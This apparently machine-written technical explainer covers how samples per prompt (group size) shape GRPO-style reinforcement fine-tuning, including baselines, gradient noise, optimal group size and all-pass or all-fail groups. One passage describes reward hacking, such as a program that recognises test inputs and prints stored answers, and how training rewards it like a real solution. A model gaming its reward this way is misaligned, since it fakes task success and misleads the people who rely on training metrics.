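# How the number of samples per prompt changes what reinforcement fine-tuning rewards

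## What it means to sample one prompt several times

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model, when the model can already write fluent text. The model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use reinforcement fine-tuning mostly for tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, programming, and work with search engines and other tools.

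In most current methods, the model attempts each task several times before its weights are updated. The number of attempts is the group size, G (papers also write N, K, n or R). It is a hyperparameter, a setting that engineers choose and the model does not learn. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calls it crucial and adds that it "remains largely chosen by trial and error".

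### One training step

The *policy* is the model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π_θ(y|x) to every possible answer y, where θ is the model's weights. A *rollout* is one answer drawn from this distribution, including any reasoning the model writes before its final answer. Because the model generates words partly at random, eight rollouts on the same prompt can differ, with some right and some wrong.

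One step of training then goes as follows.

1. The training software draws B prompts from the training set.
2. The policy produces G rollouts for each prompt, independently of one another.
3. A verifier scores every rollout.
4. For each prompt, the software compares the G scores and turns them into G signed numbers, the *advantages*.
5. The software changes the weights so that rollouts with positive advantages become more probable and rollouts with negative advantages less probable. The next step starts from the updated policy.

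A *verifier* is whatever assigns the score, or *reward*. The simplest kind is a program that returns yes or no. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models from Nvidia, describes a verifier for competitive programming that compiles the model's C++ code, runs it against tests written for the problem, and gives 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. Mathematics can be harder to check, since a correct answer may take several valid forms. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model on mathematics. They matched answers by rule while the problems were easy, then switched to a second language model as judge when the problems got harder. Their reward also included a separate point for following the required format.

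When the reward is pass or fail, each prompt has a *pass rate* p, the probability that a single rollout earns the reward. A prompt with p = 0.25 averages two passes in a group of eight, though a given group may have five, and about one group in ten has none. The pass rate depends on both the prompt and the policy, so it changes during training. In one run in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model's average pass rate on its training problems started at 0.071, roughly one pass for every two groups of eight, and levelled off between 0.50 and 0.54 after about 150 steps.

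### The policy gradient

With a pass-or-fail reward, the plainest aim for training is to raise the average pass rate over the training prompts. As a formula, the objective is

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\,p(x)\,], \qquad p(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y|x)\,r(x,y),$$

where r(x,y) is the reward for answer y and p(x) is the pass rate of prompt x. Improving J takes a direction: the small change in the weights that raises J fastest, which is its gradient. Nobody can compute that gradient by going through every possible answer, because there are far too many. A standard identity turns it into an average over answers that the policy itself produces:

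$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\,r(x,y)\;\nabla \log \pi(y|x)\,\big].$$

The average runs over the training prompts and over answers drawn from the policy π, and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights θ. This is the *policy gradient* in its score-function form. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* splits the expression into two factors. ∇ log π is the direction in weight space that makes the answer more likely, and the number in front of it measures how good the answer was. To estimate the gradient, we sample many answers, find the change in the weights that would make each one more probable, scale that change by the answer's reward, and average the results.

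The logarithm corrects for common answers appearing in the sample more often than rare ones. Since ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π, dividing by the probability cancels this overcounting. The logarithm is also convenient because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments in which the model writes), so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. One score for the whole rollout multiplies every term in that sum. If a rollout wanders and makes a mistake but recovers and ends on the right answer, training therefore reinforces all of its tokens, including those in the mistake.

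In practice, training software subtracts a reference value, or *baseline*, from the reward before multiplying, which makes the estimate less noisy. The result, after any further scaling, is the *advantage*.

### From scores to advantages

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) takes its baseline from the group. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper form of proximal policy optimization, an older method that trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the reward; GRPO replaces the prediction with the average reward of several answers to the same question. For rewards r₁ to r_G in one group, the advantage of rollout i is

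$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where r̄ is the average of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. This is the *normalised advantage*. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, keeps only the top of the fraction, which gives the *mean-centred advantage*:

$$\tilde{A}_i = r_i - \bar r.$$

A closely related method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), subtracts the average reward of the other G − 1 rollouts from each rollout's reward. Lambert shows that this difference equals the mean-centred advantage times G/(G − 1), which is 8/7 for a group of eight.

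If two of a prompt's eight rollouts pass, the average reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433.

| | Each of the 2 passes | Each of the 6 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Mean-centred advantage | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Leave-one-out advantage | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| Normalised advantage (GRPO) | +1.73 | −0.58 |

(Some software computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G, in which case the bottom row becomes +1.62 and −0.54.)

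Within the group, the methods differ only in scale. In both, each pass has an advantage three times as large as each fail's, with the opposite sign, and the advantages sum to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.433, multiplies every advantage in the group by about 2.3. The factor would be 2 with four passes out of eight and about 3 with one pass, so the division changes how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others in the same step. If all eight rollouts had passed, or all had failed, every mean-centred advantage would be zero and the prompt would add nothing to the update.

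Both the normalised and the mean-centred versions are in current use. Tang and colleagues normalised within each group. *Olmo 3* (2025) and *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) leave out the division by the standard deviation. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source training library, gives the normalised formula, but users can turn off the division or divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts instead.

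The original GRPO objective also limits how far an update can push a token's probability and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. The limit has an effect only when the software makes several updates from the same rollouts. Hugging Face's defaults are one update per batch and no penalty, so the update depends almost entirely on the advantage.

All of these formulas depend on the task only through r. A *reward hack* is a rollout that earns the reward without doing the intended task, such as a program that recognises the test inputs and prints stored answers. If one of the two passes in the worked example were a hack, its mean-centred advantage would be +0.75, the same as the correct solution's, and the update would make both more likely. The hack would also count towards the pass rate, because p is the probability of earning the reward. This equals the probability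 of solving the problem only if the verifier is sound. Hacking can look like progress on a training chart. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training runs that went wrong, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### The sample budget

The *sample budget* of a step is its total number of rollouts, B × G. Rollouts are the natural unit for this budget because the policy has to generate each one token by token, sometimes for tens of thousands of tokens. *Faster Synchronous On-Policy RL via Straggler-Aware Group Sizing* (Khan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which generation accounted for 80 per cent of latency.

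An engineer can make groups larger by using fewer prompts or by generating more rollouts. With 64 rollouts per step, the engineer can sample sixteen prompts four times each or four prompts sixteen times each. Sampling all sixteen prompts sixteen times each takes 256 rollouts, and so more computation. If these larger groups give better results than groups of four on the same number of prompts, the cause may be the group size or just the fourfold increase in data per step.

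Experiments on group size differ in what they hold fixed, and it is easy to miscount the rollouts. Khan and colleagues generate 64 rollouts per step at every group size they test, and all their runs go through the same set of training prompts. A run with groups of sixteen covers only four prompts per step, so it needs four times as many steps as a run with groups of four and generates four times as many rollouts in total. Training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO took them 4.05 hours with groups of four and 16.49 hours with groups of sixteen, on the same software.

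Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, warn against comparing runs at the same number of updates. After k updates a run has consumed k × B × G rollouts, so the run with the larger batch has seen more data and may look better for that reason alone. They plot results against the cumulative number of rollouts instead.

Changing the group size can also change the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in each update. Thinking Machines' *RL Hyperparameters*, a company's guide for users of its training service, recommends scaling the learning rate with the square root of the number of distinct problems in a step. Li and colleagues start from a rule that scales it with the square root of the total number of rollouts. If B × G is fixed, going from groups of eight to groups of thirty-two halves the learning rate under the guide's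 rule but leaves it unchanged under Li and colleagues' rule. So the finding that larger groups helped means little until one knows whether the number of prompts, the number of rollouts and the learning rate stayed fixed.

*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, but recipes from 2025 and 2026 tend to use fewer. *QUEST* (2026), on research agents, uses groups of 8. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) and *Ring-Zero* use 16, and *Tmax* (2026), on agents that work in a computer terminal, goes up to 32. Some of these recipes also give the number of prompts, which shows how they divide the budget between prompts and samples.

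| Recipe | Prompts per step (B) | Group size (G) | Rollouts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tmax* | 8 | 32 | 256 |
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning* | 128 | 8 | 1,024 |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, agent tasks | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, video | 128 | 16 | 2,048 |
| *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* | 128 | 16 | 2,048 |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, reasoning | 256 | 16 | 4,096 |

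The budget varies by a factor of four across the three Nemotron 3.5 stages, entirely because the number of prompts changes. G stays at sixteen in every stage, for both coding agents and video questions.

That habit is harmless if group size affects only the noise in the update. Choosing G would then be a statistical problem, which is how Gong and colleagues treat it. For a given budget, they look for the group size that brings the estimated gradient closest to the true one. Small and large groups would push the model in the same direction on average, but small groups would do so less steadily. However, a rollout's advantage depends on the other rollouts in its group, and in GRPO the divisor depends on them too. Changing G might therefore also change the average direction, and so change which prompts and kinds of answer training favours.

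## The group average as a baseline, and the noise it removes

Whether the group size G affects the average direction of the update depends on the rule that turns rewards into advantages. With mean-centred advantages, a larger group makes the update less noisy and slightly longer but does not change its average direction. The proof uses a statistical technique called control variates.

### Control variates

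Suppose a school nurse wants to know the pupils' average weight but has time to weigh only twenty of them. The school's records give the average height of all the pupils. If the twenty are taller than average, they are probably heavier than average too, and the nurse can correct the estimate downwards. Height here is a *control variate*, a quantity with a known mean that varies together with the quantity of interest.

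In symbols, let F be the quantity whose mean we want and C the control variate, with known mean m. Replace F by

$$F - \beta\,(C - m).$$

The term in brackets averages zero, so the mean is still that of F, whatever the coefficient β. The variance does change:

$$\text{Var}(F) - 2\beta\,\text{Cov}(F,C) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(C).$$

The variance is smallest at β = Cov(F,C)/Var(C), which leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original variance, where ρ is the correlation between F and C. For example, a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36 per cent. A badly chosen β can make the estimate noisier than the original, but it cannot change the estimate's mean.

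### Why a baseline adds no bias

The plain policy-gradient estimate, reward times log-probability gradient, goes by the name REINFORCE and comes from a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. Write s(y) for the log-probability gradient ∇ log π(y|x) of a rollout y. Its mean is known exactly, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one:

$$\mathbb{E}[s(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y|x) = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y|x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

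So s can serve as a control variate for r·s, with the baseline b as its coefficient. If b is independent of the rollout y, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(r-b)\,s] = \mathbb{E}[r\,s] - \mathbb{E}[b]\;\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathbb{E}[r\,s] = \nabla p(x),$$

which is the gradient of the prompt's pass rate. The baseline may depend on the prompt, on the current weights or on other rollouts, and it may be a poor guess at the reward. The only requirement is independence from the rollout whose reward it adjusts. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, prove the same result for a whole batch, where every rollout can have its own baseline.

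Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, use a model small enough to check this by hand. It has a single weight, which sets the pass rate p through a logistic curve. The log-probability gradient is then 1 − p after a pass and −p after a fail, and the true gradient of the pass rate is p(1 − p). The possible estimates from one rollout are:

| Pass rate p | Baseline b | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a fail | Mean | Variance |
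|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.0576 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

The mean is right in every row. At p = 0.5, subtracting the pass rate removes all the noise. At p = 0.9 it makes the estimate 64 times as noisy as having no baseline. The trouble is the rare fail, whose log-probability gradient is nine times as long as a pass's. The baseline that minimises the variance weights each reward by the squared length of s:

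$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,\|s\|^2\,r\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,\|s\|^2\,]},$$

which equals 0.1 in this case. Zeng and colleagues credit a 2004 paper by Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter for the dependence on ‖s‖², and add that the squared lengths are usually too expensive to compute for a large model. Practitioners therefore aim for the pass rate itself.

If the length of s is uncorrelated with the reward, the best baseline, b*, reduces to the average reward. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*. It is more plausible for a language model than for the one-weight model, because the length of s depends on every token in the rollout and not just on whether the answer passed. They also tested the baseline on 500 arithmetic questions, using three increasingly skilled versions of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. With groups of 4 to 64,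 the estimate without a baseline was always the furthest from the true gradient, and an idealised estimate that used the true average reward was the closest.

### The other rollouts as the baseline

The pass rate is unknown during training, so the software has to estimate it. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) attributes the simplest estimate, the running average of all rewards so far, to Williams. This average takes almost no extra computation, but it is the same for every prompt, so nearly every rollout scores above it on an easy prompt and below it on a hard one.

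With several rollouts per prompt there is a better estimate. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, gave each sample the average of the others as its baseline:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

The rollouts are independent draws, so b_i is independent of rollout i and the proof above applies. As Lambert explains, the estimator is exactly unbiased because b_i leaves out rollout i's own reward. The baseline requires no extra sampling because training already uses the other rollouts as gradient samples. If two of eight rollouts pass, each passing rollout has a baseline of 1/7 and each failing rollout has a baseline of 2/7.

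Kool and colleagues were training a model to solve the travelling salesman problem, where duplicate samples waste effort. Their follow-up, *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020), derives an unbiased estimator that avoids duplicates and has a built-in control variate. Ahmadian and colleagues brought the leave-one-out method to language models, with rewards from a model of human preferences. In their tests, even plain REINFORCE beat proximal policy optimization (PPO), by 3.2 to 20.3 per cent in win rate. They also varied a setting in PPO that trades bias for variance, and the least biased and noisiest version earned the highest reward. They argue that this is because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, which makes its gradients less noisy than those of a model that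 starts from random weights. If so, keeping the estimate unbiased matters more than removing the remaining noise.

### Including a rollout's own reward

The mean-centred advantage subtracts the average of the whole group, which includes the reward of the rollout itself. That breaks the independence condition. The expected contribution of rollout i becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[(r_i - \bar r)\,s_i] = \mathbb{E}[r_i s_i] - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\mathbb{E}[r_j s_i].$$

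For every j other than i, r_j and s_i are independent and the expectation is zero. Only the term j = i survives, and it equals E[r_i s_i]/G. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}[(r_i - \bar r)\,s_i] = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla p(x).$$

So the bias only shortens the step, without changing its direction. This holds for every group, not just on average, because the mean-centred advantage is always (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out advantage.

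The factor is 0.5 for groups of two, 0.75 for four, 0.875 for eight and 0.984 for sixty-four. Going from groups of eight to groups of sixty-four lengthens the expected step by 12.5 per cent, which an engineer can undo by lowering the learning rate. Often no adjustment is needed, because the popular optimiser Adam scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a constant factor nearly cancels. The factor does matter if the training objective has another term, such as a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Groups of two halve the reward's gradient but leave the penalty's gradient unchanged, so the penalty counts for twice as much relative to the reward.

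The *pass-rate weight* w(p) is the factor by which a training rule multiplies, in expectation, the gradient of a prompt's pass rate p. It is 1 for leave-one-out advantages and (G − 1)/G for mean-centred advantages, where G is the group size. Neither value depends on p, so easy and hard prompts keep the same relative weight at every group size, and the objective remains the average pass rate. This argument does not extend to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because the divisor depends on the rollout's own reward and differs from group to group.

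### Where the noise comes from

Zhou and colleagues rewrite the leave-one-out gradient as an average over pairs of rollouts. For one prompt it equals the average, over all pairs i and j in the group, of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_i - s_j)(r_i - r_j).$$

A pair of samples contributes only if one passes and the other fails. It then contributes half the difference between their log-probability gradients, which makes the pass more likely and the fail less likely. In a group of eight with two passes, 12 of the 28 pairs are mixed. Statisticians call this kind of average over all pairs in a sample a *U-statistic*. Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1948 how to split its error into uncorrelated parts.

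For the policy gradient, the error to split is the *mean squared error* (MSE), the expected squared distance between the estimated gradient and the true one. Gong and colleagues give it exactly, for B prompts and G rollouts each:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}.$$

The constant c₁ measures how much the true gradient varies between prompts. Because of this variation, a step that samples only B prompts will miss the average gradient over the training set even if it uses each sampled prompt's exact gradient. More rollouts per prompt do not reduce this error. The constant c₂ measures the noise from sampling rollouts when the baseline is the true pass rate, and c₃ measures the extra noise from estimating the pass rate from the other rollouts.

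The second and third terms come from splitting each advantage in two:

$$r_i - b_i = (r_i - p) - (b_i - p).$$

The first part is the advantage with a perfect baseline. Multiplied by s_i and averaged over G independent rollouts, it has variance c₂/G. The second part is the error in the baseline, which has variance p(1 − p)/(G − 1) because it is an average of G − 1 rewards. Multiplied by s_i and averaged over the group, it contributes

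$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2\;p(1-p) + \|\nabla p(x)\|^2}{G(G-1)}.$$

The ‖∇p(x)‖² term arises because rollouts i and j appear in each other's baselines, so their errors are correlated. The two parts are uncorrelated with each other, so their variances add. Averaging the numerator over prompts gives c₃.

Gong and colleagues found c₃/c₂ between 0.91 and 1.01 on five training sets. When c₂ and c₃ are about equal, estimating the baseline increases the rollout noise by a fraction 1/(G − 1), which is 100 per cent for groups of 2, 33 per cent for 4, 14 per cent for 8 and under 2 per cent for 64. This fits the arithmetic test by Zhou and colleagues, in which the group baseline was close to the idealised one at G = 8 and nearly indistinguishable from it at 32 and 64.

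A better baseline helps most in the smallest groups, and a larger group is not the only way to get one. Zeng and colleagues pull each prompt's leave-one-out average towards the average of the other prompts in the batch:

$$b = (1-\lambda)\,(\text{average of the prompt's other rollouts}) + \lambda\,(\text{average of the other prompts}).$$

Neither average includes the rollout's own reward, so the gradient stays unbiased. With v the average variance of the leave-one-out averages and u the variance of the true pass rates across prompts, the best λ is

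$$\lambda^* = \frac{B-1}{B}\cdot\frac{v}{u+v}.$$

For 64 prompts whose pass rates average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3, u is 0.09 and the average p(1 − p) is 0.15. With groups of four, v = 0.15/3 = 0.05 and λ* = 0.35, so about a third of the baseline comes from other prompts. With groups of sixteen, v = 0.01 and λ* = 0.10. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen mathematics models on 64 prompts with four rollouts each, and measured lower gradient variance and higher accuracy with this mixed baseline than with the leave-one-out baseline alone. Mixing in other prompts therefore gives part of the benefit of larger groups without extra rollouts.

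### The best group size for a fixed budget

Let N = B × G be the sample budget. Putting B = N/G into the formula gives

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\left(c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G-1}\right).$$

A larger group means fewer prompts, so the first term grows. The third shrinks as the baseline improves, and the second does not depend on G at all. Setting the derivative to zero gives c₁ = c₃/(G − 1)², and so

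$$G^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}.$$

By this criterion, the best group size does not depend on the budget N, so a team that doubles its budget should sample twice as many prompts and keep the group size the same.

In an invented example with N = 1,024, c₁ = 1 and c₃ = 225, G* = 1 + √225 = 16, which gives 64 prompts per step. The total error also depends on c₂, which is 225 here, in line with the measured ratios.

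| G | B | c₁G | c₃/(G − 1) | Sum of the two | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 4 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 0.297 |
| 8 | 128 | 8 | 32.1 | 40.1 | 0.259 |
| 16 | 64 | 16 | 15.0 | 31.0 | 0.250 |
| 32 | 32 | 32 | 7.3 | 39.3 | 0.258 |
| 64 | 16 | 64 | 3.6 | 67.6 | 0.286 |

Groups of 4 and 64 more than double the part of the error that depends on G. But most of the error is c₂, so the total rises by only 19 per cent for groups of 4 and 14 per cent for groups of 64. Halving or doubling the optimal group size raises the total by under 4 per cent. A group that is too small is worse than one that is too large, because the excess over the minimum is c₁(G − G*)²/[N(G − 1)]. A group of 4, which is 12 below the optimum, therefore adds more error than a group of 64, which is 48 above it.

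The real ratios vary widely. Gong and colleagues measured c₃/c₁ at training step 150, using only the last four of the models' 28 layer blocks to save computation. The last column follows from the formula.

| Training set | c₃/c₁ | G* |
|---|---|---|
| Base conversion (synthetic) | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Decimal arithmetic (synthetic) | 28.2 | 6.3 |
| Prime factorisation (synthetic) | 40.9 | 7.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 290.9 | 18.1 |
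| DAPO-Math-17k (harder mathematics) | 507.3 | 23.5 |

Sixteen samples per prompt, a common choice in recent recipes, looks sensible for the two real mathematics sets. With the ratios measured for GSM8K, the gradient error at sixteen samples is within 0.1 per cent of the minimum. For base conversion, where prompts differ more relative to the rollout noise, the error is about 74 per cent above the minimum.

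One measurement may not stay valid for a whole training run. An earlier version of the formula, by Zhou and colleagues, was √(c₃/c₁), without the 1. They called the optimum universal, meaning that it depends on the data and the model but not on the budget or the number of steps. However, they defined the constants as the largest values over all possible weights, so the constants could not change during training. Gong and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, let the constants vary with the weights. They found that the best group size changed between checkpoints, and that the best size for the first step tended to be too large later.

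### Choosing the group size during training

If the optimal group size G changes during training, the software has to keep re-estimating it. In experiments published in November 2026, Gong and colleagues did this using pilot samples of b prompts with g rollouts each. The software estimates c₁ and c₃ from each pilot, computes G, and keeps that value until the next pilot. Pilots run at steps 0, 25 and 50, and then every 50 steps. The weight update uses separately drawn rollouts, so the choice of G does not depend on the same rewards as the gradient.

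The difficult part is c₁, a small number in the denominator of a ratio. The obvious estimate is the sample variance of the prompts' estimated gradients, but this also picks up rollout noise. Its expected value is

$$c_1 + \frac{c_2}{g} + \frac{c_3}{g(g-1)}.$$

In the invented example, a pilot with 32 rollouts per prompt would give an estimate of about 8.3 for c₁, when its true value is 1. The resulting group size would be about 6 instead of 16.

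The standard remedy is to subtract the bias, which makes the estimate of c₁ right on average. Individual estimates still vary, and because the formula divides by the estimate, low ones distort the result more than high ones. If the true value is 1, an estimate of 1.9 gives a group size of 12, while an estimate of 0.1, which is off by the same amount, gives 48. An estimate of zero or below gives no answer, and the software has to use the largest group size allowed. This happens almost half the time when c₁ is small compared with its estimation error. The biased estimate is safer in that situation because the leftover noise keeps the denominator away from zero. Measuring c₁ directly with enough precision to avoid the problem takes too many rollouts for ordinary training. For four of the five sets in the table, Gong and colleagues used 3,200 prompts with 3,200 rollouts each, or over ten million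 rollouts per set.

Their solution is a *pessimistic* estimate. For each candidate G, it adds a multiple k of the standard error to the estimated gradient error, and then picks the G with the lowest total. In a simplified form, with hats for the corrected estimates and any negative ĉ₁ replaced by zero, the choice is

$$G = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{\hat c_3 + k\,\text{se}(\hat c_3)}{\hat c_1 + k\,\text{se}(\hat c_1)}}.$$

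The standard error term keeps the denominator above zero. Gong and colleagues set k to about 1.28, the 90 per cent point of the normal distribution. If c₃ is known exactly, an estimate of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.9 gives a denominator of 1.25 and a group size of about 14. The software finds the standard errors by recomputing the estimates with one block of pilot prompts left out at a time, which needs no further rollouts.

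They first tested how well each method chose the group size G for a single gradient estimate. They took 19 checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on six synthetic tasks and GSM8K, and approximated the true gradient at each with 1,024 prompts and 256 rollouts per prompt. They then tried 30 pilot sizes, from 8 prompts with 4 rollouts each to 128 prompts with 128 each, and estimated the gradient from 512 rollouts at the group size each method picked. The pessimistic method had a lower average excess error than both alternatives in 27 of the 30 settings. The bias-corrected method did worst when pilots were small and about as well as the pessimistic one when they were large.

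The second test compared the method with fixed group sizes over full training runs, using the same number of rollouts per step. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on three synthetic tasks and GSM8K, with 512 rollouts per step and five runs per setting. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 800 math problems with 256 rollouts per step, and a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained on programming problems.

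| Training | Average accuracy, adaptive G | Best fixed G | Worst fixed G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tasks and GSM8K, 1.5B model | 64.38% | 63.73% (G = 4) | 57.95% (G = 64) |
| Ten mathematics benchmarks, 8B model | 45.14% | 44.47% (G = 64) | 40.81% (G = 4) |
| Three programming benchmarks, 1.3B model, eight answers per problem | 38.06% | 37.55% (G = 16) | 36.95% (G = 8) |

The adaptive runs beat the best fixed size each time, but only by 0.5 to 0.7 points, which is too small to be strong evidence. On each of the four tasks with five runs, the margin is smaller than the standard deviation of at least one of the two settings. The other two comparisons rest on single runs, and the eight-billion-parameter results vary erratically, with fixed sizes of 16, 32 and 64 scoring 44.20, 41.39 and 44.47 per cent. The stronger argument for the adaptive method is that it matched or beat the best fixed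 size without a sweep, even though that size was 4 in one study and 64 in another. The pilots took between 7 and 10 per cent of the training time, and the fixed-size runs were not given equivalent extra time.

Accuracy also did not reliably rise when gradient error fell. On base conversion, groups of four scored 70.18 per cent and groups of sixteen 67.22, as the error formula would suggest. On GSM8K, fixed sizes from 2 to 64 all ended between 78.68 and 79.33 per cent, although the measured ratios imply about 73 per cent more gradient error for groups of two than at the optimum. The formula covers one step of plain gradient ascent with leave-one-out advantages. It does not cover Adam, repeated updates on the same rollouts, division by the standard deviation, or how to split a total budget between larger steps and more steps.

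It also assigns every prompt the same number of rollouts, even though the variance of the reward, p(1 − p), differs between prompts. The variance is 0.25 for a prompt the model solves half the time and about 0.01 for one it solves once in a hundred attempts. Gong and colleagues suggest larger groups for prompts with more variable rewards, since extra rollouts may add little for very easy and very hard prompts.

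## Groups in which every answer passes or every answer fails

If the model solves a prompt once in a hundred attempts, all eight rollouts in a group will usually fail, and if it nearly always solves the prompt, all eight will usually pass. Both are *tied groups*, in which every rollout earns the same reward. Papers also call them silent, degenerate or zero-variance. Small groups tie far more often than large ones, and some remedies for ties change how much each prompt counts.

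### What a tied group contributes

When all the answers in a group pass or all fail, every reward equals the group average, so every mean-centred or leave-one-out advantage is zero. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is zero here too, so the software adds a tiny constant to the divisor and the advantage stays zero.

GRPO's optional penalty for drifting from the reference model is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that this KL term still has a gradient when every advantage is zero, so a tied group only pulls the model back towards the reference. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) leaves tied prompts out of its experiments for this reason. Without a KL term, a tied group contributes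 no gradient, though its rollouts take as much compute to generate as any others. A small extra reward, such as a point for format, can break a tie.

### How often groups tie

A group of G independent rollouts passes throughout with probability p^G and fails throughout with probability (1 − p)^G, so the tie probability is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Pass rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
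|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 32% | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 66% | 43% | 19% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 81% | 66% | 44% | 19% | 4% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% | 53% |

When a prompt is hard, so that each answer has only a small probability p of passing, a group needs about 0.7/p samples to have a 50% chance of containing both passing and failing answers. That is 14 samples at p = 0.05 and 70 at p = 0.01.

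Applying the formula to a training set's average pass rate can greatly underestimate its tie rate. Suppose half the prompts have p = 0.05 and half have p = 0.95. At the average of 0.5, the formula gives a tie rate of 0.8 per cent for G = 8, but 66 per cent of the groups will tie. The formula is convex in p, so the tie rate of a mixed set is never below the rate at its average pass rate. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) states this bound as a proposition.

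Bay and Yearick estimated the tie rate for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 competition and textbook problems. Each problem comes with the number of times Llama-3.1-8B solved it in 64 attempts. They put these solve rates into the formula, and for smaller groups they also drew samples from the 64 logged attempts.

| | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |
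| Direct draws | 59% | 43% | 30% | – | – |

At the common group size of eight, about 44 per cent of prompts would give no reward-driven gradient. The estimates for large groups are less reliable. Llama failed all 64 attempts on 4.0 per cent of the problems and passed all 64 on 7.2 per cent, so the observed tie rate for groups of 64 is 11.2 per cent, well below the 17 per cent that the formula predicts. The formula overestimates because solve rates measured on 64 attempts are more spread out than the true pass rates. Bay and Yearick also treat the 11.2 per cent as tied at every group size, but 64 straight failures do not prove that a problem is unsolvable, since a problem with p = 0.01 has an even chance of producing them.

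Ties were even more common in logged training runs. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained on the MATH dataset with groups of eight and recorded ties in 58.8 per cent of 16,882 steps. The rate rose from 53.6 per cent early in the run to 61.8 per cent later on. In a run from *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, 69 per cent of 800 logged groups tied, mostly because every answer failed, and the rate was highest before the model improved. The tie rate can rise or fall during training because hard prompts stop producing all-fail groups and easy ones start producing all-pass groups.

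*Beyond Variance* (2026), which trains on only two prompts with pass rates near 1/G and 1 − 1/G, calls ties frequent but harmless, because the software skips the update. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Train Less, Learn More*. They compared checkpoints from two GRPO variants and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-fail prompts and relative test performance. This is weak evidence of harm, because a model that is worse at mathematics will have more all-fail groups whatever the cause.

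### The claim that group-relative advantages are biased

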